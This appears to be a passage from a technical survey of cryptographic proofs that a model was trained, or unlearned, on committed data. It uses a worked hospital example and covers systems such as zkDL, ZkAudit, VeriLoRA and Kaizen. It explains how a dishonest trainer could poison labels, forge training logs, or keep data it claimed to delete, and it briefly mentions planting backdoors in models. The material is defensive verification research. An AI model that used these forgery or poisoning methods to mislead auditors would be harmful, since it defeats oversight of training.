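But a developer can also invent the data before training. It could train one model on stolen records, use that model to label made-up patients, commit to the labeled data on time, and honestly train a second model on it. The stolen records influence the second model through the labels, even though the proof of its training is correct.

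To rule this out, someone the developer doesn't control, such as the hospital, has to vouch for the records, for example by signing them. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* excludes forged committed datasets from its threat model and relies on outside authentication, trusted sources or additional proofs to rule them out.

### Poisoned records and records without effect

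A record can be false even if its signature is genuine. Suppose someone on the ward changes the second patient's label from 8 days to 12 before the hospital computes its digest. The server then trains correctly on the committed records. After one step from (1, 1), the weights are (1.7, 1.9) instead of (1.1, 1.1), and the prediction for the first patient, who stayed two days, rises from 3.3 days to 5.5. All four claims in the table are still true, and the proof is still valid.

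Further proofs about the committed records can catch crude errors. *ZKBoost*, for example, verifies that every label is 0 or 1. A rule that no stay exceeds 30 days would catch a label of 80 but not a false label of 12. An auditor who may see the data can also run statistical tests for poisoning. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that existing tests would probably expose a backdoor planted through the data, unlike one planted through the random numbers. The proof of training makes such tests more useful because it shows that the server used the same records the auditor inspects. If the hospital later discovers the false label, the digest and the proof show which models were trained on it.

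Conversely, the server can read a record that has no effect. In the step from (4, −1), it read both patients and the weights did not change. If the server rounds weights to tenths, an update of 0.04 disappears. A record that the model already predicts well has little influence, because a small error gives a small gradient.

A proof that the server read every record does not show that every record affected the model. Proof of reading is enough for most purposes, since honest training often includes records that no longer change the model. A hospital paid for each useful record would need proof of something else, such as how much the model changes when the server leaves that record out. Proving that directly takes a second training run.

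### Why weights cannot show that a record is absent

A patient who has withdrawn consent wants the opposite assurance, that the server did not use their record. The finished weights cannot prove this, because training with the record and training without it can produce the same weights. Suppose patient 5 has the same features and label as patient 2. Wherever the training log lists record 2, the server can write record 5 instead, and every set of weights in the log remains correct.

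Thudi and colleagues call such a replacement forging, and show that it doesn't need identical records. The gradient of a batch is an average, and averages of large random samples are close to each other. Let g be the average gradient of b randomly drawn records, μ its expected value, and σ² the total variance of a single record's gradient. Then

P(‖g − μ‖ ≥ ε) ≤ σ²/(bε²).

With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, a batch of 1,000 records has at most a 10% chance of landing 0.1 or more away from μ. Two independent batches are therefore within 0.2 of each other at least 81% of the time. With 100,000 records per batch, this rises to at least 99.8%. The paper concludes that someone who can choose the batch size and draw unlimited data can forge training logs to within any positive tolerance.

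In an experiment with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues deleted one image from the log. For each step that had used the image, they drew many random batches from the remaining images and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the difference was around 10⁻⁶. Even when they drew replacements from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the difference stayed below 10⁻⁴.

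An auditor who reruns the log notices such a difference only if it exceeds the tolerance. Suliman and colleagues measured how much honest runs vary on the same kind of network. Repeating a step on the same type of graphics card changed the weights by about 10⁻⁸, while switching to another type could change them by 10⁻⁶. A tolerance of 10⁻⁸ may therefore reject an honest trainer who used different hardware, but raising it to 10⁻⁶ lets a forger hide larger differences. Baluta and colleagues, whose work Suliman and colleagues discuss, would accept no difference at all. On ordinary hardware, this is practical only if the auditor has the trainer's original equipment and software. A proof in fixed-precision arithmetic can be checked exactly on any machine, because its equations either hold or fail.

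A smaller tolerance leaves fewer forgeries. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that the volume of data that can serve as a forgery is at most on the order of ε^((d − r)/2). Here ε is the tolerance, d is the number of values in the data, and r is, roughly, the number of directions in which changing the data hardly changes the update. If d − r is 10, a tolerance 100 times smaller reduces the bound by a factor of ten billion. But a forger does not have to find a replacement by chance, because Patient 5 is an exact replacement already in the dataset.

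Thudi and colleagues point out that proving the computation does not solve this problem by itself. After finding its replacement batches, the server can run the training steps with them and prove those steps. The proof correctly shows that the server never read record 2, although the server chose the batches to reproduce that record's effect.

A schedule computed from the auditor's seed removes this choice. In the example with identical patients, the server would have to read record 5 twice in every epoch, and the product check would fail. *zkUnlearner* (2025) defines the attack as a formal game, which the forger wins by finding a batch of any size that excludes the deleted records and gives nearly the same gradient. The paper proposes defences against two known methods: searching random batches, and replacing each deleted record with its nearest neighbour of the same class.

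With the schedule fixed, the server can combine a proof of training with a proof that a record is absent from the committed set to show that it did not train on that record.

### Verifiable unlearning

These two proofs are enough for a model that never changes, but many services keep adding records and have to remove some when people ask. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer reflects certain records. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues) defines what a server has to prove in this setting.

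The security definition covers the model's whole history. A single proof that the server ran an unlearning algorithm would be too weak, because the original model might not come from the stated records. Separate proofs of each training and unlearning step would also be too weak, because the server could delete patient 2's record in March and add it again in April. In the security game, the server wins if all its proofs verify and a record it deleted in one round is back in the training set in a later round. A protocol is secure if no efficient server can win with more than negligible probability.

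The users and the server first agree on three functions, which initialise the model, train it on new records and unlearn old ones. All three are deterministic, and the seed is part of the public parameters. This makes the result reproducible, but if the server sets those parameters, it can still try many seeds and choose the one whose result it prefers.

The unlearning function determines what a deletion means. Retraining starts training again without the deleted record. Amnesiac unlearning subtracts the updates the record caused. A third method runs training in reverse on the record, which increases the model's error on it.

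In the run where the server read patient 2 and then patient 1, patient 2 changed the weights by (+0.3, +0.4) and patient 1 changed them by (−0.21, −0.42), which gave (1.09, 0.98). Amnesiac unlearning of patient 2 subtracts (0.3, 0.4) and leaves (0.79, 0.58), whereas training on patient 1 alone would have given (0.9, 0.8). The results differ because the server computed patient 1's update from weights that patient 2 had already changed. A proof of amnesiac unlearning would be valid even though patient 2's data still affects the model.

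The server keeps two lists of record hashes, one for the records in the training set and one for deleted records. In every round, it publishes a commitment with four hashes, covering the two lists, the model, and any other information that the functions need, such as stored updates. The protocol then works as follows:

1. **Initialisation.** The server proves that both lists are empty and that the model is the output of the agreed starting function.
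2. **Proof of training.** When it adds records, the server proves that none of them is on the deleted list, that it appended them to the training list, and that it ran the training function on them. The deleted list must stay the same.
3. **Proof of update after a deletion.** The server proves that it moved the record's hash from the training list to the deleted list and ran the unlearning function.
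4. **Proof of absence.** The server shows the user that the record is on the deleted list. Since the other proofs keep the two lists separate, the record cannot be in the training set.

The deleted list is a hash chain. Starting from a fixed value Ψ₀, the server computes Ψ₁ = H(Ψ₀ ‖ h2) when it deletes patient 2 and Ψ₂ = H(Ψ₁ ‖ h7) when it deletes patient 7. To prove to patient 2 that their record is on the list, the server sends Ψ₀ and h7. The patient hashes their record to get h2, recomputes Ψ₂ and compares it with the published value. This proof grows with the number of later deletions. A Merkle tree would give shorter proofs, but a chain makes it easy to prove that the server only adds to the list.

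Knowledge soundness means that a server that produces valid proofs must know the datasets behind them. Once the hash of patient 2's record is on the deleted list, it has to stay there, because removing or replacing it would require a hash collision or a false proof. Every later proof of training shows that no new record's hash is on that list, so the server cannot add patient 2's record back.

Eisenhofer and colleagues tested the protocol by training a linear model for three epochs on 100 records of ten features each. Proving the initial training took about four and a half minutes, and checking the proof took just over a minute and a half. They then deleted ten records.

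| | Retraining | Amnesiac unlearning | Reverse training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 8.1 million | 616,000 | 919,000 |
| Proving the deletion | 4 min 58 s | 2 min 18 s | 53 s |
| Checking the proof | 1 min 48 s | 49 s | 20 s |

Reverse training is the fastest to prove, although it needs more equations than amnesiac unlearning. Its equations contain fewer terms, and the server doesn't have to prove the hashes of stored updates. Proofs of absence took less than a second with all three methods.

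This is a lot of computation for a tiny model. Training it takes only several thousand multiplications, so a user who could see the records could retrain the model much faster than they could check the proof. Another variant of the same proof system reduces checking to under a second after about eight minutes of setup, but proving the training then takes about 34 minutes. Larger models also take longer to prove. A neural network with one hidden layer of four neurons took 24 minutes on the same amount of data.

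### What a proof of deletion cannot prevent

The protocol protects patient 2 only if someone keeps checking the server's proofs, because the server could add the record again in any later round, and its invalid proof would have no effect unless someone noticed it. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest relying on a majority of honest users or on a trusted auditor. Everyone who checks must also see the same commitments, or the problem of conflicting digests returns.

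The server can add the data back under another user's name. Each record includes a user identifier, so the values (3, 4) and 8 have a different hash when the server attributes them to a made-up patient. In the 2022 version of their paper, Eisenhofer and colleagues explicitly leave this attack out of scope. They note that a public log of all added data could reveal the repetition, but banning repeated values would also exclude an honest patient who happens to have the same ones.

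The protocol also does not show that the server has erased anything. The server can move patient 2's hash to the deleted list and keep the record in another file. It can also keep the old model, or secretly train a second model on all eight records. None of this affects the published commitments, so every proof still verifies. Customers can use proofs of inference to check that their answers come from the updated model, but the hidden copies would remain. Eisenhofer and colleagues treat secure erasure as a separate and difficult problem.

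## Proving a single training step

A training run repeats one short calculation many times, so a server that can prove one step can in principle prove them all. The proof of a step starts from a commitment to the old weights and ends with a commitment to the new ones. The server has to show that it read the right records, computed the predictions and the gradient, and applied the update.

### The stages of a step

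The hospital's first two patients form the batch again. Their features make up a matrix X, their labels make up a list y, and the weights w are (1, 1). The learning rate is now 1/8 instead of the earlier 0.1, because 0.1 can't be written exactly in binary.

1. The server reads the batch, with features (1, 2) and (3, 4) and labels 2 and 8.
2. In the forward pass, it computes the predictions p = Xw = (3, 7).
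3. It subtracts the labels to get the errors e = p − y = (1, −1).
4. In the backward pass, it computes the mean gradient g = Xᵀe / 2 = (−2, −2) / 2 = (−1, −1). Here Xᵀ is the transpose of X, the same table with rows and columns exchanged.
5. It updates the weights to w − g/8 = (1.125, 1.125).

For the first stage, the auditor needs to know that X contains the scheduled records. *zkDL* (Sun and Zhang, 2023) describes an early system for proving neural-network training in which the trainer commits to each record separately before training starts. The auditor picks the batch's commitments and combines them at a random row, as it can with KZG commitments to records. The server must then use the values behind the combined commitment in the rest of the proof.

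The third and fifth stages involve only subtraction once the server has computed the update. If the commitments can be added together, the auditor can subtract the commitment to y from the commitment to p to get the commitment to e. The update uses the slope of the loss (half the mean squared error) but not its value (0.5 here), so the server doesn't have to prove the value unless the auditor wants to know it.

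The two matrix products need sumcheck. The transpose adds no work, because the extension of Xᵀ is the extension of X with its two variables swapped. Before averaging, the gradient is (−2, −2), and its extension at column 5 is −2. The features at column 5 have the extension 6 + 2x, and the errors have the extension 1 − 2x, so the server sends

(6 + 2X)(1 − 2X) = 6 − 10X − 4X².

The polynomial's values at 0 and 1 are 6 and −8, which add up to −2. If the auditor picks the challenge 4, its value is −98, which equals 14 × (−7), the product of the two extensions' values at 4.

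The auditor now has two claims about X, one from the forward pass and one from the backward pass, and both have to match the same commitment. Otherwise, the server could compute the predictions from the hospital's patient records and the gradient from different records.

### The same step in whole numbers

A proof system works with whole numbers, so the server multiplies every value by a fixed scale and rounds. At scale 16, a weight of 1 becomes 16. The old learning rate of 0.1 would become 1.6, which rounds to 2 and so represents 1/8.

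Multiplying two numbers at scale 16 gives a result at scale 256, so the server has to divide by 16 to get back to the original scale. For the mean gradient, it divides by 32 because it also averages over two patients.

| Stage | Exact values | At scale 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 1, 1 | 16, 16 |
| Predictions | 3, 7 | 768 and 1,792, divided by 16: 48 and 112 |
| Errors | 1, −1 | 48 − 32 = 16 and 112 − 128 = −16 |
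| Mean gradient | −1, −1 | −512 and −512, divided by 32: −16 and −16 |
| Learning rate × gradient | −0.125, −0.125 | −32 and −32, divided by 16: −2 and −2 |
| New weights | 1.125, 1.125 | 18, 18 |

These divisions leave no remainder, but a second step with the same two patients includes one that does. In that step, the mean gradient for the second weight is 18, and multiplying it by the learning rate gives 2 × 18 = 36. Since 36/16 = 2.25, the server supplies the quotient 2 and the remainder 4, and proves that 36 = 16 × 2 + 4. The second weight changes from 18 to 16.

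Other answers also satisfy the equation. A server could claim a quotient of 5 and a remainder of −44, which would change the weight to 13. The proof therefore needs a range check that the remainder lies between −8 and 7. It also needs a range check on the quotient, because 16 × 78 equals 36 modulo 101. A quotient of 78 with remainder 0 therefore satisfies the equation, and would change the weight to −60, which represents −3.75.

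The correct proof still certifies a rounded result. The exact new weight would be 0.984, but the server proves that it is 1. At this scale and learning rate, a mean gradient smaller than 0.25 does not change the weights. At a scale of 2¹⁶, the threshold drops to about 0.00006.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues found that the rounding rule matters a great deal. To round a/c to the nearest whole number b, their system ZkAudit uses the equation

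2a + c = 2c × b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c.

For 36/16, this is 88 = 32 × 2 + 24. Earlier proof systems for inference dropped the remainder. In ZkAudit's comparison of the two rules on pretrained image classifiers, dropping the remainder lowered accuracy by 9.6 to 11.3 percentage points. These models were only making predictions, and in training the errors would also build up from step to step.

The paper's range check has a small gap because it requires 2c − r to be at least 0, when it should be at least 1. The server can therefore round an exact half such as 40/16 to either 3 or 2, since 96 equals both 32 × 3 + 0 and 32 × 2 + 32. One such choice changes a weight by only one unit, but a training run involves a great many roundings.

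With proper rounding and enough precision, training in whole numbers works well. ZkAudit's classifiers reached 38.5% accuracy on skin diseases, 79.7% on flowers and 49.8% on cars, which is 0.5 to 0.7 points below ordinary floating-point training. But more precision makes proving slower. Doubling the scale doubles the size of the lookup tables, and proving one step on one image took 47.5 seconds at a scale of 2¹² and 328.3 seconds at 2¹⁵.

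### What the backward pass adds

The hospital's model has only one layer. In a deeper network, each layer multiplies the previous layer's output A by its own weights W to get Z = AW. If G_Z is the gradient for Z, the backward pass computes two further products:

- G_W = Aᵀ × G_Z, which the server uses to update the layer's weights
- G_A = G_Z × Wᵀ, which it passes down to the layer below

A training step therefore has three matrix products per layer, while inference has one. (The first layer needs only two, because training doesn't update the patients' features.) The witness is also larger, because it has to include all the gradients, with a remainder for each rescaled value. The formula for G_W uses the outputs A, called activations, again, so the server has to keep or recompute every layer's activations and prove that both passes used the same ones.

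ReLU also links the two passes, because it lets a gradient through only where its input was positive in the forward pass. Suppose the hospital's model gets a hidden layer of two units with weights (1, 1) and (3, −2), and the prediction is the sum of their outputs. For the first patient, the units compute 3 and −1. ReLU replaces the −1 with 0, so the prediction is 3 and the error is 1, as before. In the backward pass, both units receive a gradient of 1, but ReLU replaces the second unit's gradient with 0, so this patient doesn't change that unit's weights. If the server could falsely treat the second unit as active during the backward pass, the unit's weights would get the gradient (1, 2) even though the unit contributed nothing to the prediction.

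zkDL prevents this with a single sign bit for each input to ReLU, 1 for negative and 0 otherwise. The server commits to the bit and uses it in both directions:

- output = (1 − sign) × rescaled input
- gradient for the input = (1 − sign) × rescaled gradient for the output

In the December 2023 version, the server commits to all the binary digits of each number before rescaling. At scale 16, the second unit's −1 is represented as −256 at this point. In ten digits this is 1100000000, where the first digit, the sign bit, counts as −512 and the second as 256. The first six digits give the rescaled value, −32 + 16 = −16, and the last four give the remainder, 0. When the leading digit of the remainder is 1, the server adds one to the rescaled value, which rounds it to the nearest whole number.

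The server then proves that every digit is 0 or 1 and that the digits together give −256. These checks establish the sign and keep the quotient and remainder in range. Sun and Zhang designed a separate protocol for ReLU because handling the digits with a general-purpose sumcheck took more than 90% of the proving time.

### Proving the layers side by side

GKR goes through a network one layer at a time because each sumcheck leaves a claim about the previous layer. zkDL removes this dependency at every ReLU. The server has already committed to the digits that both neighbouring layers depend on, so it can prove each layer separately and check that the results match the commitments.

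zkDL stacks the layers' tables into one large table, padding smaller layers with zeros, and runs a single sumcheck on it. Separate proofs for sixteen layers would be sixteen times as long as one, but stacking sixteen layers adds only four rounds to the sumcheck, because it adds four binary digits to every address. The total amount of computation stays about the same, but a graphics card can work on all the layers at once. The December version stacks the tables of several training steps in the same way. The drawback of stacking is that the server must commit to many intermediate values that it would never have to commit to with GKR.

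### Softmax and the error it feeds back

Most classifiers end in a softmax, which zkDL does not prove. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that earlier systems, including zkDL, trained classifiers with squared error instead. With softmax and cross-entropy loss, the error for each class is its predicted probability, minus 1 for the correct class. Backpropagation starts from this error, so a badly rounded probability distorts every gradient in the network.

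Suppose a model has two classes, and the exponentials of their scores are 1/2 and 1. The probabilities should be 1/3 and 2/3. At scale 16 the exponentials are 8 and 16, and their sum is 24. The server could divide in three ways:

- Dividing directly gives 8/24 and 16/24, which round to 0 and 1. At scale 16, these stand for 0 and 1/16.
- Rescaling the sum first turns 24 into 2, and the results are 4 and 8, or 1/4 and 1/2.
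- Multiplying the exponentials by 16 once more gives 128/24 and 256/24, which round to 5 and 11, or 0.31 and 0.69.

ZkAudit uses the third way. If the second class is correct, this gives errors of 5 and −5, close to the exact values of 5.33 and −5.33. The second way would give 4 and −8.

Language models need more precision in their attention layers than one lookup table can provide. VeriLoRA, which Liao and colleagues first called zkLoRA, scales the scores by a total of about 2⁶⁴. It splits each exponent into five digits, looks up each digit's exponential in a separate table of 65,536 entries, and multiplies the results. With decimal digits, for example, e⁻²³ = e⁻²⁰ × e⁻³, so two tables of ten entries can replace one of a hundred.

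VeriLoRA's server also chooses a number to subtract from all the scores so that the probabilities add up to one. The published protocol lists checks for the digits, the exponentials and their product, but none for that sum. A server could subtract too much and report probabilities of 1/4 and 1/4 for two equal scores instead of 1/2 and 1/2. To prevent this, the proof should show that each row of probabilities adds up to one, within rounding error.

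### Questions about the committed data

ZkAudit builds its audits on proofs of gradient steps. The developer hashes every record and publishes the hashes in sorted order. Public random bits then determine the order in which training reads the records. For each batch, the developer makes a SNARK that covers the forward pass through every layer, and the backward pass and weight update for the layers it is training. At the end, the developer publishes a commitment to the final weights.

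An auditor can then ask for any function of the data and the weights, and the developer proves its answer against the same commitments. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried several such questions:

- A copyright holder asks whether the training set contains anything similar to a certain picture. For a set of 1,020 flower images, the answer cost $108 in rented computing, or about ten cents per image.
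- A user of a film recommender asks whether the service ranks a film lower than its model implies. Estimating the film's rank to within five percentage points cost $0.42, and to within one point $10.59.
- A researcher asks how the recommendations would differ if the training inputs had been different. The developer has to train twice and prove both runs, which cost $8,456.

ZkAudit's copyright audit can catch altered copies because it compares features that a model extracts from the images. Its result depends on the similarity threshold, which both sides should agree on before the developer computes anything. In the first version of zkDL, a copyright holder can confirm in 0.05 milliseconds that an image is not in the training set, but this check covers only exact copies.

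If no public source of random bits is available, ZkAudit takes them from the Merkle root of the committed data. This brings back the problem of a developer trying many seeds, because changing the random string in one commitment produces a new root and therefore a new reading order.

### Fine-tuning an adapter on a fixed model

zkDL and ZkAudit belong to the years when proofs of training covered small image classifiers and recommenders. VeriLoRA extends them to language models of up to 13 billion weights, but only for a form of fine-tuning that leaves almost all the weights alone.

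Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it has about 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they have only 65,536.

The hospital's model is too small to benefit, but it can illustrate the update. W is frozen at (1, 1), B starts at (0, 0), and A starts at 1. The gradient for the combined weights is (−1, −1), as before. The gradient for B is this gradient times A, which is also (−1, −1). The gradient for A is the dot product of the combined gradient with B, which is 0. One step with learning rate 1/8 changes B to (0.125, 0.125) and leaves A at 1. The combined weights are now (1.125, 1.125), although W has not changed.

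VeriLoRA adapts one matrix in the attention part of each layer. For each step, the server proves the forward pass, the gradients for A and B, and the updates to both matrices. Sumcheck covers the matrix products, and lookup arguments cover softmax, the activation function and its derivative. The system also uses lookups for transposes and elementwise products. The benefit of these extra lookups is unclear, since swapping two variables gives the transpose, and sumcheck can prove elementwise products directly, as it does in zkDL.

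Freezing the weights reduces the work by a smaller factor than it reduces the number of trained weights. The server computes G_W only for the one matrix per layer that has an adapter, because the gradients for A and B follow from it, and it never updates the frozen weights. But the forward pass still runs through the whole model, and the error must still pass back through the frozen matrices to reach the adapters in lower layers, so most of the matrix products in the step remain.

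The published equations cover only part of that path. They carry the gradient from a layer's output to its adapter but omit the gradient for the layer's input, which the layer below needs and which involves the derivative of softmax. A proof limited to these equations would let the server choose the gradient that each layer below the top one receives.

The protocol also has no step that ties each batch it samples from the dataset to a data owner's digest. A hospital that wanted proof that the server had used its records would have to add that step. The statement being proved would also have to fix the base model, the starting values of A and B, and the batch schedule.

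### Reported times for one step

| System | Model | Batch | Hardware | Time to prove one step | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL (December 2023) | Network with 10 million weights | 64 | One A100 graphics card | 6.2 s | 12 kB proof and 270 kB of commitments |
| ZkAudit (2024) | MobileNet v2, an image classifier | 1 image | Amazon g4dn.8xlarge server | 47.5–328.3 s | 9 kB proof |
| ZkAudit (2024) | Small film recommender | 1 example | Same server | 3.2–23.8 s | 4.6 kB proof |
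| VeriLoRA (2025) | Six language models, 3 to 13 billion weights | 1 text | One A100 graphics card | 122–249 s, plus 156–554 s for commitments | 136–233 MB of commitments |

The figures for zkDL depend on the version of the paper. The first version, also from 2023, reports proofs of less than 20 kB, generated in less than a minute per step, for a 16-layer network with more than 200 million weights and batches of 128 images. The December version reports results for a much smaller network, and its headline figure of under one second per step is an average over at least 16 merged steps. The project page, the University of Waterloo's *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, gives one minute per update for a network of 10 million weights and says that the lookup argument from zkLLM has since replaced zkDL's protocol for ReLU. A journal version by Sun, Bai and colleagues (2025) followed.

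zkDL takes about a tenth of a second per example. ZkAudit takes roughly 500 to 3,400 times as long per image, depending on the scale. Much of this difference is probably because zkDL runs on a graphics card and uses a protocol designed for one kind of network, while ZkAudit uses a general-purpose SNARK. ZkAudit also proves the softmax, and its auditor needs only about ten milliseconds to check each proof.

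VeriLoRA takes 4.5 to 13.5 minutes to produce a proof for one text, including the commitments. Checking the proof takes 1.9 to 3.7 seconds. The server processes the layers one at a time, so the work fits into the card's 80 GB of memory, although the layers use up to 3,920 GB in total. The experiments do not measure how well the fine-tuned models perform, so they don't show whether whole-number fine-tuning is as accurate at this size as ZkAudit found it to be for small classifiers.

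## Proving a whole training run

The hospital's run has forty steps, and forty valid step proofs do not yet prove the run. The proofs also have to fit together.

Three training steps in whole numbers at scale 16, each using the first two patients as the batch, take the weights from (16, 16) to (18, 18), then (17, 16), then (18, 17). A dishonest server could prove the first step and then submit proofs of two steps that each start and end at (64, −16). These are the weights (4, −1) from the earlier example, which a training step leaves unchanged. All three proofs are valid, but the returned model comes entirely from the other hospital's data.

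To prevent this, the auditor checks that the commitment to the weights at the end of each step matches the one at the start of the next. Balan and colleagues similarly require that, throughout an AI pipeline, the inputs to each process be the outputs of the previous one.

Many training methods carry more than the weights from one step to the next. AdamW, a common method for language models, updates each weight using running averages of its past gradients and their squares. With a typical setting, the first average becomes 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the new gradient. If the gradients are −1 and then 0.5, the average is −0.1 after the first step and −0.04 after the second. If the server could reset the average to zero between the steps, it would be 0.05 after the second, and the weight would move in the opposite direction. The commitments therefore have to cover these averages as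 well as the weights.

A membership check accepts any records from the set, so the proof of each step must also show that the batch is the scheduled one. It must show that the assigned record numbers follow from the seed and the step number, and that the batch consists of the records at those positions in the dataset that the hospital's digest commits to.

An auditor can collect all the step proofs and make these comparisons directly. ZkAudit's proofs are 9 kB each, so a run of 100,000 steps would produce 900 MB of proofs and take about 17 minutes to check. With VeriLoRA, even 10,000 steps would produce 1.4 to 2.3 TB of commitments and take 5 to 10 hours to check.

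### Recursive proofs

Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the server can write the check as equations and prove it too. Let c₀, c₁, c₂ and c₃ be the commitments to the weights in the three-step run.

1. The server proves that the first scheduled step leads from c₀ to c₁. Call this proof π₁.
2. The server puts π₁ into the witness of a second proof, π₂. This shows that the server knows an acceptable proof for the path from c₀ to c₁, and that the second scheduled step leads from c₁ to c₂.
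3. The server puts π₂ into the witness of π₃, which adds the step from c₂ to c₃ in the same way.

The auditor receives only π₃, together with c₀, c₃, the digest, the seed and the number of steps. If π₃ is acceptable, the server must know an acceptable π₂, and therefore an acceptable π₁. This reasoning requires knowledge soundness, because acceptable proofs of false statements may exist even though nobody can feasibly find them.

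Both π₂ and π₃ cover one training step and the check of one earlier proof. The fortieth proof would cover the same amount, so it would be no longer than the second and take no more time to check. But the server still has to make forty proofs, and each takes as much work as proving a step plus a check. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that proving every iteration inherently takes the prover work proportional to the number of iterations.

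Cryptographers call this method incrementally verifiable computation. It applies whenever a function runs repeatedly on its previous output and some new private input.

In a chain of this kind, the server makes the proofs in sequence. It can instead prove the three steps separately, on different machines, and then merge neighbouring proofs. After showing that π₁ and π₂ contain the same c₁, it merges them into a proof of the path from c₀ to c₂, then merges the result with π₃. Forty steps need 39 merges in six levels. Having fewer levels than a chain also makes security easier to prove. The usual security arguments involve recovering the witness one level at a time, and the work can multiply at each level, so they need extra assumptions for long chains.

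### Folding

The check inside each recursive proof can require a lot of computation, because it may include hashing and elliptic-curve operations. Folding postpones most of this work. The server combines two claims into one claim of the same form, adds the next claim to it, and proves only the final combination.

One multiplication in each of the three steps is the second patient's error times that patient's first feature, written here as plain 3. The errors are −16, −2 and −13, so the products are −48, −6 and −39.

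To fold the first two claims, the server computes a cross term, −16 × 3 + (−2) × 3 = −54, and commits to it. It then receives a random challenge, for example 2, and computes

- error: −16 + 2 × (−2) = −20
- feature: 3 + 2 × 3 = 9
- product: −48 + 2 × (−54) + 2² × (−6) = −180

The combined claim is true, since −20 × 9 = −180. Folding in the third step works the same way. The new cross term is −20 × 3 + (−13) × 9 = −177. With a challenge of 3, the combined claim becomes −59 × 18 = −1,062.

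If the server had claimed −7 for the second product, the combined claim could be true for at most two values of the challenge, whatever cross term the server chose, so in a large field the combined claim would almost certainly be false.

In a real system, the server folds all the equations of a step at once and uses commitments that can be added together. Each recursive proof only has to show that the server combined the commitments correctly. This greatly reduces the extra work per step, but the server must still commit to every step's witness and compute the cross terms, so its total work remains proportional to the length of the run.

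### Logistic regression

Garg and colleagues prove a whole run without recursion. Their model is logistic regression, which multiplies features by weights, like the hospital's model, but then converts the result into the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. They tested their method on a 4 GB dataset of 262,144 records with 1,024 features each.

The proof uses a technique called MPC-in-the-head. The server simulates several parties doing the calculation together, each holding random-looking pieces of the numbers. It commits to everything each party sees, and the auditor then picks a few parties to inspect. Their pieces reveal nothing about the data, but a server that cheated may be caught, depending on which parties the auditor picks.

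This technique makes rounding efficient. Suppose the parties need the remainder when a secret number, 36, is divided by 16, as in the weight update. They add a random mask, say 1,000, and reveal only the sum, 1,036. The sum has remainder 12 and the mask has remainder 8, so the secret number has remainder 12 − 8 = 4. The server can prepare the masks before it sees any data.

Showing the auditor everything that the chosen parties saw would make the proof as long as the training computation. Garg and colleagues therefore replace the additions and multiplications in those views with short proofs. The total length grows with the number of records but not with the number of features. They divide the protocol into three phases:

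| Phase | Depends on | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Neither data nor model | No measurement | No measurement | Under 140 MB (estimate) |
| Data checks | Data | 3,690 s | 2.5 s | 5.3 MB |
| Online | Data and model | 518 s | 24 s | 196 MB |

Training the model takes about 1 second with ordinary arithmetic and 11.5 seconds in the 128-bit field that the proof needs. Without the offline phase, proving takes about 4,200 times as long as ordinary training, or 370 times as long as training in the field. The server can reuse the data checks when it trains another model on the same records.

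The server can also load the computation from disk in pieces, so its memory does not limit the length of the run. Garg and colleagues mention that an earlier attempt with a general-purpose proof system ran out of memory on a linear model with only 2,000 records.

The proof establishes all four data claims if the hospital made the digest, the auditor supplied the seed, and the statement sets the starting weights to agreed values. It shows that every batch came from the committed records in the scheduled order, and it covers every update.

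### Gradient-boosted trees

*ZKBoost* proves training runs of XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another. Each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it, so it depends on them much as a training step depends on the steps before it.

Suppose the hospital's label only indicates whether a patient stayed longer than five days. It is 0 for the first patient and 1 for the second. Half of the labels are 1, so both patients start with a score of 0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. The first tree lowers the first patient's score by 0.2 and raises the second's by 0.2. The probabilities are now 0.45 and 0.55, and the second tree has to correct errors of 0.45 and −0.45.

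A trainer must finish the first tree before starting the second, but a server that makes the proof afterward already has both trees. It can therefore calculate every patient's score after each tree and then prove the trees in parallel. For each tree, it adds up the errors in each leaf and proves that the leaf values follow from these sums and that every split was the best available. The proof needs no recursion, because all the checks refer to the same committed scores.

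This enforces all four data claims for agreed settings, such as the number and depth of the trees. Every tree uses every record, the starting score comes from the labels, and the algorithm makes no random choices that the server could exploit.

*ZKBoost* also includes range checks against numbers that wrap around in the field. Even with these checks, it is 3 to 6 times faster than an earlier system, Sparrow, on a simpler kind of tree model. However, the auditor has to take part in the protocol, so a hospital could not simply pass the proof on to a regulator or a patient.

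### Neural networks

Three systems use recursion to prove the training of neural networks. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system tested on an image classifier. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) proves the training of a recurrent network that processes text. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes VFT, which fine-tunes language models with adapters.

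| System | Model | Proving time per step | Final proof | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | VGG-11, 10 million weights, batches of 16 | 22 min | 1.36 MB | 103 ms |
| SUMMER | Mini-Char-RNN, 12 million weights | 70.1 s | 165 kB | 20 ms |
| VFT | Language model of unstated size, adapters only | 16.8–31.2 s | 4–6 MB | Under 200 ms |

The figures for Kaizen come from the February 2024 version. Later papers give about 15 minutes per step. At 22 minutes per step, a thousand steps would take 15 days and cover only 16,000 images, although the auditor would still check the result in a tenth of a second.

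Kaizen proves each training step with a GKR-style protocol and then composes the proofs recursively. It reduces the overhead of recursion by using polynomial commitments that the server can aggregate across steps. It is 43 times faster than general-purpose recursive proofs, and its memory overhead is at most 1/224 of theirs.

After every step, the server has a proof of the whole run so far, so it can stop early without having chosen the number of steps in advance. But it could also stop at whichever weights it prefers, so the auditor should fix the number of steps beforehand. Kaizen's proof shows that the server applied gradient descent correctly to the committed dataset. To establish the other data claims, the statement being proved must also fix the starting weights and the batch schedule.

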